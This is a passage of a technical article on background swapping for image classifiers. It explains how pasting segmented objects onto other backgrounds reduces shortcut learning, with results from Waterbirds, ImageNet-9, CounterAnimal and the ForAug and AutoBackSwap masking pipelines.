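# Background swapping: pasting objects onto other backgrounds so that image classifiers stop relying on the scene

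## The link between object and background, and the idea of swapping

Background swapping trains image classifiers on edited photographs. A program cuts the object out of one training image, pastes it onto the background of another, and keeps the object's label. Researchers do this because classifiers tend to recognise an object partly by its usual surroundings, and make mistakes when those surroundings change. Once every kind of object has appeared on every kind of background, the background should no longer help the classifier guess the label.

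An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks that learn from a large set of pictures, each with a label. The label "cow" doesn't indicate which pixels show the cow. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a rule that detects grass and a rule that detects the animal get almost the same score. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls the grass rule a shortcut. The paper also uses the word for the grass itself, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. In the paper's toy example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons always appear in the other two corners. A small network trained on these pictures did very well on new ones with the same layout,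 but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned position. Rules based on shape or the number of white pixels would also have fitted the training data, and more pictures with the same layout could not have separated the three rules.

Current models show the same reliance on backgrounds in a milder form: they classify mainly by the object but get some of their accuracy from the scene. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that removing the natural context around an object lowered models' accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points, and that six representative models still named the right class 13.3% of the time when the object was missing.

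### The Waterbirds counts

The usual worked example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by pasting birds onto scenes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 4,795 images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

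In each row, 95% of the birds are on the expected background. That share differs between the columns because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Waterbirds appear in 1,057 of the 1,241 images with a water background (85%) and in 56 of the 3,554 with a land background (1.6%). A classifier that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%.

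Each cell of the table is a group: all the images that share a label and a background type. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the classifier does worst,

$$\text{WGA} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g .$$

The background-only rule scores 95% on average and 0% on this measure, since it gets every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong. A real network lands somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way and got 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group. (Their test set divides each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Their average then weights the groups by their share of the training set.)

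### Why training picks up the background

The ordinary way is standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM. It looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average error over the $n$ training images:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Every image counts equally in training, so the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds carry 5% of the weight. Sagawa and colleagues still report near-perfect training accuracy in every group, including the smallest, which has 56 images of waterbirds on land. This suggests that a large network can memorise so few images without learning a rule that works for new ones.

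The background seems to gain so much influence, even when the bird predicts the label perfectly, partly because networks learn it faster. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, show this for a small two-layer network. Their inputs are strings of $d$ entries, each plus or minus one. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, which is harder to learn, and the third entry agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of cases. The network's weight on the third entry grows exponentially fast. Once that entry alone classifies most examples with a wide margin, little error remains to drive learning of the real rule. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent. *Mitigating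 Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also derives, in a different simplified model, that the shortcut is learned before the real feature.

Backgrounds match the third entry fairly well, since they are often visually simple and cover much of the picture. But the proof only applies if the exceptions become vanishingly rare. For a fixed $\lambda$, such as the 5% in Waterbirds, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut.

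Experiments on real networks resemble this second case. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4% respectively. (The 73.8% and the earlier 60.0% come from different training recipes.) When they tested the same networks on birds against plain grey, all three scored about 94%. The networks had therefore learned to tell the birds apart almost equally well, even when the background alone was enough to classify every training image, though earlier training on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, probably helped. They failed when a misleading background outweighed the bird. Each network's score for a class was close to a sum of two terms, one from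 the bird and one from the background.

In *Decompose-and-Compose*, Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible result with heat maps of the pixels that drove each prediction. On Waterbirds, the average bird pixel mattered more than the average background pixel. On a harsher dataset, which joins a photo of a car or truck to an easy handwritten digit that correlates with the label, the digit mattered more. A classifier with a shortcut therefore doesn't always ignore the object; on Waterbirds, at least, it uses the bird but gives the background too much weight.

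An obvious repair is to count the rare groups more heavily in the training error, or to refit the network's last layer on a set where all groups are equally large, as Kirichenko and colleagues do. Both methods need images that break the correlation, and Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out that a handful of such images will not cover the variety within a group, however heavily they are weighted. If there are no images of waterbirds on land, there is nothing to reweight, but background swapping can create some.

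### What pasting does

The cut needs a mask, a map $m_i$ with the value 1 on the foreground pixels of image $x_i$ (the object that decides the label) and 0 on the background (everything else). The composite is

$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = m_i \odot x_i + (1 - m_i) \odot b_j, \qquad \tilde{y}_{ij} = y_i ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel and $b_j$ is the background of image $j$. Image $j$ had an object of its own, so $b_j$ has a hole that needs infilling; Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues fill whatever part of it still shows with the average colour of the current batch of images. The label comes from image $i$.

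Pasting a bird from one of the 1,057 images of waterbirds on water onto a background from one of the 3,498 images of landbirds on land produces a waterbird on land, a group that originally had 56 images. There are about 3.7 million such pairs, although they contain only 1,057 different birds. If the program picks backgrounds without regard to the label, waterbirds appear in 23% of composites with water backgrounds and 23% of those with land backgrounds. This is the same as their share of the training set, so the background no longer helps predict the label.

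Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one feature of an image reduces uncertainty about another. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, measure the confounding between two features as twice their mutual information. For the Waterbirds counts, the mutual information between background and label is about 0.54 bits, out of the 0.78 bits of uncertainty in the label. Pairing objects with backgrounds at random reduces it to zero.

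The reasoning behind this is causal. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, use cows and camels. Nothing about a pasture turns an animal into a cow. The two go together because something else, such as the country where the photographer stood, influences both:

$$\text{label} \leftarrow \text{object} \leftarrow \text{hidden common cause} \rightarrow \text{background}$$

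The object and the background together produce the image. Properly breaking the link between them would mean intervening on the landscape, by physically moving a cow to a desert and photographing it there. In the graph, this deletes the arrow from the hidden common cause, the country, to the background, but keeps the arrow from object to label. Pasting imitates this intervention after the photo is taken by choosing the background at random, so the country no longer determines it.

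For the imitation to be exact, editing the finished photograph has to give the same picture as changing the scene before taking it. Ilse and colleagues write this condition as

$$\text{aug}(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(\text{do}(h_d), h_y),$$

where $f$ is the process that produces the image, $h_d$ stands for the features that come from the surroundings, $h_y$ for those that go with the label, and "do" for the intervention. Plenty of common edits have no such effect on the background. CutMix, which pastes patches from one training image into another, is an example that Reddy and colleagues discuss: within any patch the object's shape and the colours around it still occur in their old combination, so the correlation survives. The cut has to follow the object.

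### What has to be true

Background swapping assumes that the label depends only on the foreground. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) make this assumption in their problem definition in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. It fits Waterbirds reasonably well but is less accurate for photographs in general. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, show a dog that is nearly impossible to identify without its owners in the picture, and a spectacled bear with partly hidden facial markings, which the surroundings help to identify. They also show a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the background suggests a snow leopard. Training on swapped backgrounds should help with the cheetah, but it discards any useful context for the dog and the bear. Swapping also doesn't remove a shortcut on the object itself, such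 as a digit's colour, because the colour is pasted along with the object.

The method also assumes that foreground and background can be separated. If the mask keeps a rim of pond around a duck, every composite contains some pond, so the old correlation is weaker but still there. The mask can also cut off the duck's bill, which removes evidence about the label. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation in general can make both kinds of error, and that in practice one usually cannot check for them. They argue that the edit can still help if it weakens the shortcut more than it damages the real signal. It seems right to test this by experiment rather than decide it in advance.

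Finally, pasting must not add anything that predicts the label. If artifacts such as seams, fill textures and leftover bits of the old object appear more often with one class than another, the classifier can use them as a shortcut in place of the background.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Papers on this subject use "counterfactual" for two quite different kinds of image. For Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues, it can be a composite that shows a duck as it would have looked in a forest, still labeled "duck". Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, use the word similarly for generated images whose factors, such as shape and background, each come from an independently drawn class. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) gives the formal version, which adds a pair $(x', y)$ for each image $x$ with label $y$, where $x'$ is what $x$ would have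 been if the irrelevant feature had taken another value. It also describes a case with text reviews in which adding such pairs fails to produce a robust classifier.

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, use "counterfactual" for the opposite edit. They remove the duck, fill the hole, and change the label to "not duck", with a training penalty of $-\log(1 - P(\text{duck}))$ on the emptied scene. They call an image "factual" if it keeps the duck and changes the background, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) uses the term the same way. The duck in the forest is therefore counterfactual in one paper and factual in another. The training signal also differs, because composites teach a network to recognize a duck on any background, while emptied scenes teach it not to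 predict "duck" from a pond alone.

"Counterfactual" has a stricter sense in the theory of causality, which Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) want to distinguish from mere image editing in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*. A counterfactual in this sense requires a causal model and three steps: infer the particular circumstances behind the image, change a variable, and recompute everything that depends on it. Background swapping changes the variable but keeps the rest of the picture fixed. This is legitimate if the object's appearance doesn't depend on the background, as the simple graph above assumes, but a real forest would also change the light on the duck's feathers.

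## Measuring how much a classifier relies on the background

Worst-group accuracy reveals the shortcut in Waterbirds because every background is labelled as land or water and the test set contains many waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Ordinary photo collections lack both the background labels and the large number of mismatched examples. To find out whether a classifier has a background shortcut worth removing, researchers make or collect pictures in which the object stays the same and the background changes, then measure how far accuracy falls. It is difficult to change the background without changing anything else in the picture.

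### ImageNet-9 and its edited versions

The standard test comes from Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*. They gathered part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The classes are broad because too few ImageNet photographs have a box drawn around the object to support the usual thousand. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class, each with a single boxed object. Xiao and colleagues made seven edited versions of it:

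| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | black box | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | box filled with background | unchanged |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a random image of the next class in the list |

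For the last five versions, an algorithm called GrabCut traces the object's outline. The backgrounds for the three kinds of composite come from Only-BG-T, whose infilling is deliberately crude. The program takes the largest rectangular strip outside the box, repeats it until it covers the picture, and fills the hole with the result. A neural network would fill the hole more convincingly, but it might have learned to repair a damaged flower by adding an insect, which would bring back the signal the edit should remove. In the test set, Xiao and colleagues also removed bad cut-outs by hand, including those that kept a lot of their old background.

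Networks trained only on pictures without the object classified 40 to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing, so the backgrounds carry information about the label. This doesn't establish that a network uses that information when the object is also in the picture, so Xiao and colleagues used the composites to test this.

### The background gap

They define the background gap as the difference between two accuracies of the same network:

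$$\text{background gap} = \text{Acc}_{\text{same-class}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random-class}} .$$

It might seem more natural to compare random-class composites with the original photographs. But a composite differs from an original in more than its background class: it has rough edges, repeated strips, and sometimes a rim of the old scene around the object. Same-class composites have all of these flaws too, so subtracting one accuracy from the other should largely cancel them. The results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the nine classes and the other on all of ImageNet, show how much this matters:

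| ResNet-50 trained on | Originals | Same-class composites | Random-class composites | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |

For the nine-class network, the gap is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points. For the ImageNet network, it is only 6.0 points. That network loses 19.9 points relative to the original images, but 13.9 of them are lost when the object moves to another background of its own class, and only the other 6.0 come from changing the class of the background. The nine-class network loses 20.7 points relative to the originals, so a comparison with the originals alone would make the two networks look about equally dependent on the background.

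Five architectures trained on an enlarged nine-class set, with every ImageNet photograph in those classes, had gaps of 13 to 22 points. Five networks trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 points. Xiao and colleagues could not explain most of the difference. Splitting the nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes hardly changed it. More accurate ImageNet models tended to do better both on backgrounds alone and on composites. Accuracy on the composites rose faster and the gap narrowed, so a model can get better at using a helpful background while becoming harder to mislead with a wrong one.

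The gap probably understates the reliance, for two reasons. First, if the program draws the random class from all nine, one composite in nine still gets a background of its own class. When the background always came from the next class in the list, the nine-class ResNet-50 scored 71.2%, or 18.7 points below its accuracy on same-class composites. Second, the classes are so broad that a seabird in a forest can count as having a same-class background, because "bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes. A network that relies on the sea to recognise gulls would lose accuracy on both same-class and random-class composites, so the gap would not show that reliance.

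### Worst cases, and images that need their background

An average can hide backgrounds that are far more misleading than the rest. For 87.5% of the foregrounds, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background made the classifier answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects, while most insect backgrounds did so much less often. The 87.5% is therefore the share of objects for which an adversary with a large stock of backgrounds could cause this error, not the error rate to expect in use.

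Because of this unevenness, a test's result also depends on which backgrounds it uses. For one version of its test, *Corner Cases* (2025) takes all the backgrounds from ten classes with scenes that strongly suggest the class, such as volleyball, snorkel and geyser. Its composites also vary the object's size and position. In any pasting test, shrinking or moving the object while changing the background can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the scene.

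Xiao and colleagues also counted how many individual images needed their backgrounds, meaning that a network classified the original photograph correctly but failed when the same object appeared on a random-class background. For a network trained on the original photographs, this was true of about 35% of the test images. In about 3%, the opposite happened, and the photograph's own background caused the error. The 35% is probably too high because it comes from comparing random-class composites with originals rather than with same-class composites. The same network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on originals to 73.8% on same-class composites, so the pasting, rather than the new scene, presumably caused some of the failures.

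### Training on the composites

The study also contains an early test of background swapping as a remedy. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 separately on each version of the smaller dataset and tested each network on all the versions. These are the results for four of the networks:

| Trained on | Originals | Same-class composites | Random-class composites | Background only (Only-BG-T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
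| Originals | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| Same-class composites | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Random-class composites | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 14.6% |
| Next-class composites | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 8.2% |

Training on random-class composites raised accuracy on such composites by 17.3 points according to the paper's text, or 18.0 according to its full results table. The background gap fell from 20.2 points to roughly zero. Accuracy on backgrounds alone dropped to about 15%, close to the 11% expected from random guessing. Part of the remaining accuracy may come from the size of the filled box, which gives some information about the object.

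Accuracy on original photographs fell by 12.7 points. Most of this loss seems to come from training only on pasted pictures, which look different from the photographs in the test, rather than from losing the background information. Training on same-class composites keeps that information, yet accuracy still fell by 10.9 points, as the second row of the table shows.

The last row shows the risk of always pairing a class with the backgrounds of one other class. If fish always appear on the background of the next class, the background predicts the label as reliably as before, but by a different rule. The network apparently learned this rule, since it scored 78.1% on next-class composites but only 8.2% on backgrounds alone, which is worse than guessing.

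A small gap also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on about four times as many photographs had a gap of 14.3 points, yet it reached 75.6% on random-class composites, compared with 71.5% from swapping on the smaller set. Comparing methods therefore requires both the gap and the accuracy.

### Photographs that nobody edited

Pasted pictures always leave some doubt about whether a network reacts to the new scene or to the editing. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, avoided pasting altogether with a test set called CounterAnimal. They aimed it at CLIP, a family of models that learn from captioned images on the web and classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. The procedure had four steps:

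1. They searched iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife photographs, for animals on the ImageNet list and took 300 to 800 recent photographs of each.
2. They removed mislabelled, damaged and ambiguous pictures by hand, along with those where the animal was largely hidden.
3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph as snow, grass, water, sky or one of ten other types.
4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

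The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model used to select the photographs recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

Over the whole set this model dropped by 30.2 points, but that figure is inflated because Wang and colleagues chose the groups to make it large. The drops for the other CLIP models, which ranged from 9 to 24 points, are more informative. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data generally had smaller drops, but a bigger training set alone did not reliably help. Networks trained on ImageNet labels dropped by 8 to 20 points. For one shared architecture, ViT-B/16, the ImageNet version dropped by 10.0 points and the CLIP versions by 14.4 to 20.9. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust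 to these particular backgrounds. The result may not hold for other backgrounds, because they picked the hard photographs from the failures of a CLIP model, and a set built from an ImageNet model's failures might favour CLIP.

A more serious problem is that the easy and hard photographs show different animals. A vulture in a tree may be partly hidden, smaller or in an unusual pose. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this by cutting out each animal, placing it on plain grey and enlarging it. If the background caused the whole drop, the two groups should then have become equally easy. For a large CLIP model, the difference fell only from 15.0 points to 8.5. The program used the correct label to help choose among candidate cut-outs, but choosing without it left a similar difference of 8.8 points. The hard photographs therefore seem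 to be 8 or 9 points harder whatever is behind the animal.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. The method groups the patches of an image by similarity, blocks CLIP's attention to one group at a time, and records how much this weakens the match between the image and the class name. An error counts as background-driven if the patches that mattered most lie on the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share of errors traced to the background was almost the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. These shares probably underestimate the background's role. If a network attends mainly to the cat but scores two species almost equally, a little evidence from the grass may determine its answer,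 and the method would still attribute the error to the animal.

CounterAnimal shows that photographs with unusual backgrounds are harder for many models, but it can't by itself show how much of the difficulty comes from the background. The grey-background check suggests that somewhat less than half does.

### How the kind of background matters

Same-class and random-class composites are two points on a scale. To cover the rest, *How Far Is Too Far?*, which also tested objects without any natural context, ranks all ImageNet classes by their distance from the class that originally stood in a scene. Two classes are close if their weight vectors in a classifier's last layer point in similar directions, and the distance is averaged over ten classifiers. The researchers then pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 infilled backgrounds and ran 35 image models on the resulting 953,862 composites.

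Accuracy fell steadily with distance in every model, by 9 to 19 points between the nearest and the farthest classes. The one CLIP model in the group followed the same trend, so learning from captions had not removed the dependence. Every point on the curve comes from composites, the same safeguard as in the background gap. Correcting for the object's size and position, and for some backgrounds and cut-outs being harder than others, reduced the average decline from 14.5 points to 9.9. A further correction for visible edges around the object made almost no difference.

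The steady decline is an average, and on 76 of the 260 backgrounds accuracy tended to rise with distance. These were more often rooms, roads and other human surroundings, while natural scenes mostly produced the expected fall. The researchers suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but they haven't tested this. The shape of the curve also depends on the definition of distance. When the researchers ranked the classes by their positions in WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, accuracy fell and then rose again. The finding is therefore about classes that classifiers treat as similar, and people may judge differently which backgrounds fit an object. The study also couldn't fully separate a mismatch in meaning from a visual one, such as lighting on the object that doesn't suit the scene.

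When the object was missing, the background often still led the models to a similar class, even when they got the exact class wrong. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object's class, compared with 2.9% expected by chance.

### Models that combine images and text

ImageNet-9 is still used to test newer models, though the strongest lose little accuracy when the background changes. Rubinstein and colleagues report 91.9% for a large CLIP model on random-class composites, compared with 76.3% for the ImageNet ResNet-50 in 2020. Isolating the object with a good mask raised CLIP's accuracy to 95.2%, a gain of only about three points. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) uses the same composites to compare ways of training an image encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into a list of features. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the features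 of original photographs, then tested it on both kinds of composite. The encoders had similar accuracy on ordinary images, but LeVLJEPA lost the least when the background changed.

Image generators make it possible to test many more backgrounds without cutting objects out of photographs. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens, producing 33,000 pictures. A CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, though a few classes hardly changed and others lost more than 50. For the conference version of *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), people rated how well the edits had preserved the object and gave an average of 4.86 out of 5. This rules out gross damage to the objects, but the drop was measured against original photographs, so some of it may come from the editing itself. Measuring that part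 would require equally edited pictures on ordinary backgrounds. In the ImageNet-9 results, the effect of editing was sometimes larger than the background gap itself.

Chat-style models that answer questions about pictures need a different test, because they don't choose from a fixed list of labels. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures a model's reliance on a cue as

$$R = \Pr[\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{misleading edit}] - \Pr[\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{control edit}] ,$$

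which applies the logic of the background gap to errors. To test the scene, the researchers erase every instance of an object but leave the things that usually accompany it. One could, for example, remove the keyboard from a photograph of a desk and ask about a keyboard. The control uses the same edited photograph but asks about an unrelated object that is also absent, so any damage from the erasing affects both terms. On two models, the researchers also made placebo edits, which moved the answers by only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. The test measures how readily a model reports an absent object because the scene suggests it. A model could do well on it and still misidentify a real object in a strange place.

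In Wang and colleagues' experiments, LLaVA and MiniGPT4 were 10.0 and 8.3 points less accurate on the hard photographs of CounterAnimal than on the easy ones, even with only 20 candidate labels. Most CLIP models had larger drops, but neither LLaVA nor MiniGPT4 reached 50% on the easy photographs, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

Backgrounds can also mislead models in tasks other than naming objects. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models on counting parts of familiar things that had been subtly altered, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. Average accuracy was 17%, apparently because the models gave the number they had memorized. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, though some of this gain may be because parts are easier to count in an emptier picture.

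### Where the background's influence goes

All these tests compare what goes into a network with what comes out. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, looked at the layers in between. They ran the same network on an image $x$ and on a matched image $x'$ whose misleading background they had removed or replaced. At layer $l$, they took the network's internal values at the background's location from the second run, put them into the first, and let the computation continue. With $z$ as the score for the class that the network originally predicted, they calculated

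$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')} ,$$

where $z_l$ is the score after the exchange. A value near 1 means that the exchange undid the background's effect, and a value near 0 means that it changed almost nothing.

The exchange worked in the early layers, but it stopped working at a median of 57 to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and architecture, and stayed ineffective after that. Wang and Lu found this pattern in 86 to 93% of the cases they examined, on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the scene and a second object act as shortcuts. By that stage, information from the background had spread to other parts of the network's internal representation. Some spreading is unavoidable, since deeper layers are designed to combine information from different locations. The result doesn't show how common background shortcuts are, because Wang and Lu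 kept only images where removing the background clearly lowered the score.

Heat maps are difficult to use as evidence of what a classifier relies on, because a map drawn from a late layer may highlight a bird while the values at the bird's location already contain information about the water behind it. Changing the background in the input avoids this ambiguity if the mask cleanly separates the bird from the background.

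## Cutting out objects and filling the holes they leave

Waterbirds comes with a pixel-level mask for every bird, but most image datasets have only one label per picture, so a program has to find the object before it can move it. ForAug, a method from 2025, prompts a general segmentation model with the object's name. AutoBackSwap, from 2026, trains a small network on a few hundred roughly labelled pictures to find the object. Both cut up the training images once, fill the holes and keep the pieces for the rest of training.

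Only the training images need this treatment. Roder and Schweighofer, who developed AutoBackSwap, considered a classifier that takes only cut-out objects as input. It would need extra work to make a reliable mask for every new photograph, so they chose to train on composites instead.

### ForAug: masks from a text prompt

Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, cut up the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. Their masks come from Grounded SAM, which joins two existing models: Grounding DINO finds the region of a picture that matches a phrase, and SAM traces the outline of the object there. The program takes four steps:

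1. It prompts Grounded SAM with the class name and a broader term from WordNet, such as "a sorrel, a type of horse". The broader term helps when the class name is rare. Moving further up the hierarchy, to "equine" for example, gives up to three masks. If two masks share at least 90% of their combined area, the program merges them.
2. For each remaining mask, it cuts out the object and fills the hole with an object-removal model, either LaMa or Attentive Eraser.
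3. It scores each pair of foreground and infilled background, and keeps the best pair.
4. It discards any background that is at least 80% infilling, since such pictures tend to look synthetic.

The score is

$$\text{score} = \log \bar p_{\text{fg}} + \log(1 - \bar p_{\text{bg}}) + \lambda \log(1 - |r - \varepsilon|).$$

$\bar p_{\text{fg}}$ is the average probability that six classifiers assign to the correct class when given the cut-out on plain grey, and $\bar p_{\text{bg}}$ is the same average for the infilled background alone. A good pair has a foreground that the classifiers recognise and a background that doesn't reveal the class. In the last term, $r$ is the ratio of object pixels to background pixels, and the term favours objects about a tenth the size of the background. Nauen and colleagues set $\lambda = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ after a search on candidates they had labelled by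 hand.

Some invented figures for a photograph of a goldfinch show how the terms combine:

| Candidate mask | $\bar p_{\text{fg}}$ | $\bar p_{\text{bg}}$ | Size ratio $r$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bird | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.38 |
| Head only | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −1.15 |
| Bird and surrounding bush | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.60 | −1.58 |

The head alone is fairly recognisable, but the rest of the bird stays in the background, so the class can still be recognised from it. The mask that includes the bush does best on the first two terms and scores worse overall only because of its size.

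That third row points to a weakness, because the six classifiers learned from ImageNet itself and so presumably share its shortcuts. A mask that includes the pond along with the duck should make the foreground look more like a duck to them and the background less like one, and both changes raise the score. Only the size term counts against such a mask, but it also penalises the correct mask for an object that fills half the picture.

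With LaMa, one H100 graphics processor can process about 5,339 images an hour, so ImageNet takes roughly 240 GPU-hours. With Attentive Eraser, it processes 374 images an hour, and ImageNet takes about 3,420 GPU-hours. Nauen and colleagues estimate that the LaMa version uses about twice as much compute as training one mid-sized vision transformer. Later training runs can reuse the output, which takes up 73 GB.

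The masks are good but not perfect. On ImageNet's validation images, an average of 91.0% of the mask's area lay inside the boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Nauen and colleagues describe three kinds of failure:

- If the label names a part of something, the mask often covers the whole. For "bell cote", a small structure that holds a church bell, it may take in more of the building.
- If a picture contains several objects of the class, the mask may miss some. It touched 98.2% of the boxes in pictures with one object, but only 66.8% in pictures with four.
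- Sometimes the mask covers almost the entire picture. The 80% rule removes these cases, along with other heavily infilled backgrounds, about 10% in all. Every class kept some backgrounds, though "odometer" kept only 30% of its own.

Missed objects are a problem because they stay in a background that is later used in an image with a different label. The score penalises such backgrounds, but it is only used to choose among at most three candidates, so it doesn't help when all of them miss the same bird.

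### AutoBackSwap: a small detector and 287 labelled images

Roder and Schweighofer avoid SAM 3, a recent large segmentation model in the same family as SAM, because it is about 30 times the size of the networks in their experiments and may perform poorly on industrial or scientific pictures that differ from its training data. They instead use a detector that only has to work on one dataset.

The detector divides each picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and estimates, for each of the 256 patches, the probability that it belongs to the object. It is an EfficientNet-B0, a small image network, with a new last layer for the patch predictions. (A later experiment in the paper refers to the detector as a ResNet-50.) If $z_k$ is 1 for a foreground patch and 0 for a background patch, and $p_k$ is the detector's estimate, training minimises

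$$-\sum_{k=1}^{256}\left[z_k \log p_k + (1-z_k)\log(1-p_k)\right],$$

with the labels softened slightly to prevent overconfidence. Flipping, rotating and shifting the pictures stretches the small training set further.

For Waterbirds, one person marked the patches that contained any part of the bird, using a tool written for the purpose. Marking 287 images took a little over four hours, or about 50 seconds each. At that pace, all 4,795 training images would have taken about 67 hours.

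In a 4 by 4 grid, each patch covers a sixteenth of the picture, so a patch with a wingtip in it is mostly background. A 32 by 32 grid gives a much finer outline, but the detector needs more labelled images to learn to predict all 1,024 patches. Roder and Schweighofer varied both the grid and the number of labelled images on a version of Waterbirds without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Grids of 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 clearly lowered worst-group accuracy, however many images they labelled. Grids finer than 16 by 16 helped a little, and only with enough labelled images.

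The four-hour figure comes from one annotator and one dataset. For their other datasets, and for the comparison of grids, Roder and Schweighofer produced the patch labels by coarsening existing pixel-level masks. For the dog dataset Spawrious, they used 400 images with masks from SAM 3. Coarsening masks is a reasonable way to simulate an annotator, but it doesn't show how long a person would need to label more complicated pictures.

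AutoBackSwap also makes two masks from each set of predictions. To cut out the bird, it keeps only patches that the detector gives a fairly high probability of containing bird, so that little of the old background is included. To empty the background, it removes every patch that might contain bird. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, a patch with a probability of 0.5 would end up in neither piece. Roder and Schweighofer set the thresholds by looking at random examples. An automatic rule based on error rates in the labelled set gave similar thresholds and almost the same results.

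### Masks that are too large or too small

Both papers tested inaccurate masks and found that cutting too much is safer than cutting too little.

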